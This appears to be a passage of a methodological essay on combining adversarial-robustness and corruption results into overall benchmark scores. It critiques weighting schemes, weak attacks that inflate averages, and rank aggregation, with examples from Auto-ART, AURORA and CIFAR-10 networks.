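All four columns in the example are percentages of correct answers, but the l_1 results range over 43 points and the hypothetical corruption results over only 8. In a mean with equal weights, the l_1 column therefore has much more influence on the ranking. A smaller l_1 budget would raise the l_1 accuracies and probably change their spread too, so the choice of budget affects the column's influence even though the weights stay equal.

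Rescaling each column, for instance from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, would even out the spread but make every score depend on which models are in the table. Rescaling is needed in any case when higher is better in one column and lower is better in another. In EasyRobust's report, a better model has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack but a lower mCE, so averaging the raw values would be meaningless.

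*AttackBench* (2024) notes that even robustness curves are not directly comparable between models with different clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy, as in the medical study, corrects for this but can give a model a higher score because its clean accuracy is low.

Dividing by a model's own best result is riskier still. *Auto-ART*, a framework for automated robustness tests, defines a competitiveness ratio as a model's mean accuracy over the norms divided by its best accuracy in any one norm. MultiRobustBench uses the same name for a different measure. Auto-ART's ratio is 54.8/77.1, or 71%, for the l_2 network in the example and 45.2/58.9, or 77%, for the three-norm network. The three-norm network scores higher although it is less accurate in every norm, because the ratio measures only how even a model's results are.

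### Where the weights come from

*Auto-ART* also has an overall security score:

S = 0.4 · clean accuracy + 0.4 · (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 · certified accuracy.

It gives no reason for the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and they can determine which model scores higher. Of Melis and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, one was trained to be easy to certify (53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% under AutoAttack, 35.84% certified) and the other was trained against attacks (73.55%, 41.99% and about zero). If the attack success rate counts all test images, the first network scores 43.3 and the second 46.2 with the original weights, but with equal weights the first scores 42.1 and the second 38.5.

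The scores also depend on the definition of attack success. Many papers count success only among the images the model originally classified correctly. With Auto-ART's own weights, that definition would give the first network 56.0 and the second 52.3.

The same thing happens in the driving results. Without any added defense, the systems GaussianLSS and SimpleBEV score 16.12 and 15.53 overall in Zhuo and colleagues' first table. GaussianLSS is better in fog and brightness, and SimpleBEV is better under both attacks. If attacks and corruptions each counted for half the score, SimpleBEV would lead by 15.0 to 14.9. These gaps are too small to establish which system is better, but the published order depends on the table listing three corruptions and only two attacks.

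The weights in the mean of 78 results correspond to a setting where 96.2% of images have a random corruption at a random severity and the other 3.8% have been perturbed by an attacker who picks a norm at random. Some product might face roughly that mix of images, although its attackers would not pick norms at random. Anyone who publishes the score should be able to name that product.

### Measurements mixed with upper bounds

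Accuracy on a fixed set of corrupted images can be measured exactly, but accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Averaging the two therefore gives an upper bound on the true combined score, and this bound is looser for some models than for others.

In the four-network example, the l_inf network led the three-norm network by 1.4 points in mean accuracy across the attacks. Scionis and colleagues also ran their own attacks, which lowered the l_inf network's l_1 accuracy from 9.1% to 7.8% and its l_2 accuracy from 64.2% to 62.7%. They lowered the three-norm network's l_1 accuracy from 41.3% to 40.3%. Averaging the lower result for each network and norm shrinks the lead to 0.8 points. Both leads are within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images.

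The error can be much larger for an unusual defense. Zhuo and colleagues developed an add-on that predicts the current map from earlier frames and uses the prediction to repair damaged input. Without the add-on, an older system called LSS scored lower under PGD (9.17) than under FGSM (10.28), as expected. With it, LSS scored higher under PGD (31.47) than under FGSM (28.42), although PGD had the same budgets and took up to 15 steps.

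Their version of PGD uses a slightly different loss, so it was not guaranteed to do more damage. But a stronger attack that does less harm is a classic warning sign. Carlini found a similar problem in DEEPSEC, where an attack on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. The add-on may make gradients less useful, or the attack images may have come from the undefended system. If a better attack brought both attack scores down to 10, the overall score would fall from 29.0 to 21.0, while the results for fog, brightness and lost frames would not change.

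Weak attacks can also make a gap between norms look too small. The abstract of *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness, but in its experiments, which cover ten CIFAR-10 networks, this is the gap between accuracy under l_inf attacks and accuracy in the worst norm. Average accuracy over norms was 12.3 points below l_inf accuracy, so the gap between the average and the worst case was only 11.2 points.

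Even the 23.5 points may be too low. Auto-ART used three attacks for l_inf, two for l_2 and only one for l_1, the norm in which these networks were weakest. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in all three norms on twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained for l_inf robustness. One had 0% accuracy in every norm. The other eleven lost 35 to 58 points of accuracy from l_inf to l_1, with an average loss of 51. The models and budgets differ (Auto-ART's largest l_1 budget is 10, not 12), but a weak l_1 attack probably explains part of the difference.

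Another problem with Auto-ART's security score is that it adds a lower bound on robust accuracy (the certified accuracy) to an upper bound (the accuracy under attack). The sum is neither a lower nor an upper bound, so it can be too high for one model and too low for another. Reporting the two bounds as a range would be more accurate.

### Duplicates and gaps in the list

A benchmark that averages over similar corruptions or attacks gives them extra weight. ImageNet-C does this with its overlapping kinds of noise and blur. Averaging over both FGSM and PGD counts much the same threat twice, once in a weak form, because FGSM is a one-step relative of PGD.

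AURORA's results show how a weak attack can inflate an average robustness score. One of the four methods in its main test, Zeroth Order Optimization, never fooled the intrusion detector, yet it counts for a quarter of the average. Leaving it out would lower the score from 65 to about 54 and the label from "robust" to "moderately robust". A developer could therefore raise the score by adding more attacks that don't work.

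The three parts of AURORA's score overlap too. The detector classified 99.3% of clean rows correctly, so nearly every changed prediction was also a new error. Under the most effective untargeted attack, 89.2% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by 88.6% of its clean value. These two nearly equal measures make up two thirds of the score.

Adding the same attack twice does not change the minimum, but leaving out a suitable attack distorts both kinds of score. Silva and colleagues repeated their test without the most effective realistic attack, using attacks in their original form, which ignore the rules of tabular data. These attacks changed up to 81.8% of predictions, but the rows they produced were impossible, so the penalty for implausible rows reduced that figure to 0.12%. The worst-case score rose from 13 to 73, which AURORA labels "robust". They warn against treating this score as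 an absolute judgment of the model. A model can look robust when the list contains no suitable attack.

For images, l_1 attacks are an obvious omission from leaderboards that cover only l_inf and l_2. Adding them would probably change which models look best overall, since many of the top l_inf networks keep only about 10% accuracy under l_1 attacks.

### When other models change the ranking

Ranking the four networks in each norm and averaging the ranks, as the medical study did across datasets, would put the l_inf network ahead of the l_1 network, with mean ranks of 2.33 and 2.50. Adding a fifth network from Scionis and colleagues' tests would reverse that order. This network was trained on l_2 perturbations and has accuracies of 26.2% under l_1, 70.3% under l_2 and 29.6% under l_inf. With it included, the l_inf network's mean rank becomes 3.00 and the l_1 network's 2.83, although the accuracies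 of both are unchanged.

In l_1, the new network ranks between the two and pushes the l_inf network, already last, down another place. It beats both in l_2 and loses to both in l_inf, so it doesn't rank between them in either norm.

This is an example of a general problem in voting theory, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule based only on the voters' rankings can always meet two reasonable conditions unless it copies a single voter's ranking. The first condition is that the rule puts A above B whenever every voter does. The second is that the order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

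The theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order. Robustness tests are often correlated, so a mean rank may cause no trouble for many sets of models. The theorem also does not cover mean accuracy, which uses the size of the differences between models as well as their order. Under mean accuracy, adding a fifth network cannot change the order of the first four. But averaging accuracies assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another, and ranks were supposed to avoid that assumption.

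Scores that divide by a fixed reference model's result, such as mCE or MultiRobustBench's ratios, avoid this problem, but the choice of reference can determine the ranking instead.

### Comparing models without one score

The simplest alternative is to publish a profile of a few results side by side. All 78 numbers would be too many to be useful, but a profile might contain clean accuracy, union accuracy over the tested attacks, average accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy on the worst corruption type. The last of these would reveal a model that does well on average but fails on foggy images.

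A profile is sometimes enough to rank two models. One model dominates another, in the Pareto sense, if it is at least as good on every result and better on at least one. In the example, the l_2 network is better than the three-norm network in all four columns, so it has a better weighted average for any positive weights. The l_1 network also dominates the three-norm network, with a tie under l_inf. None of the other three networks dominates another, so choosing between them requires judging which results matter more. Dominance becomes rare as the list of results grows, because a tiny lead on one corruption can prevent it. Ignoring differences smaller than the sampling error would help.

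Scionis and colleagues use a similar comparison to save computing time. If a new model's robustness curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. For example, they use l_inf attacks to reject the three-norm network in favor of the l_inf network. This is sensible within one norm and one set of attacks, but a new kind of attack could lower the established model's curve. Under l_1 attacks, the three-norm network is more than 30 points better than the l_inf network.

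Minimum thresholds suit buyers who must avoid any serious weakness. The example configuration for *Auto-ART* requires a robust accuracy of at least 40%. Applied to each norm separately, this rule accepts only the l_2 network. Thresholds also work well when the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy to 35.5%, the model has failed on that test set, and further attacks cannot change that. A model with 43.1% passes but could still fail under a stronger attack. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and models just above and just below it may hardly differ.

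A single score is reasonable when its weights come from a particular use. Let π be the share of images that attackers have perturbed, and suppose that all the others have ordinary corruptions. The expected accuracy is

(1 − π) · (corruption accuracy) + π · (union accuracy).

Using the hypothetical corruption figures, and the lowest attack result in place of union accuracy, the l_inf network scores 82(1 − π) + 9.1π and the l_2 network scores 81(1 − π) + 43.1π. The l_inf network is better when π is below 1/35, or about 2.9%, and the l_2 network is better above that. The other two networks never score highest. Someone who is sure that attacks affect fewer than one image in a hundred can therefore choose the l_inf network without knowing the exact share.

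The weights should also reflect how harmful each error is. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an error in fog, the break-even point falls from 2.9% to about 0.3%.

π is hard to estimate because, unlike the number of foggy days, it depends on how well attacks work against the model. If a company deploys a network that classifies only 9.1% of attacked images correctly, and people find out, the share of attacked images is likely to rise. An estimate of π from a log of past attacks may therefore be too low, especially for a model with a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.
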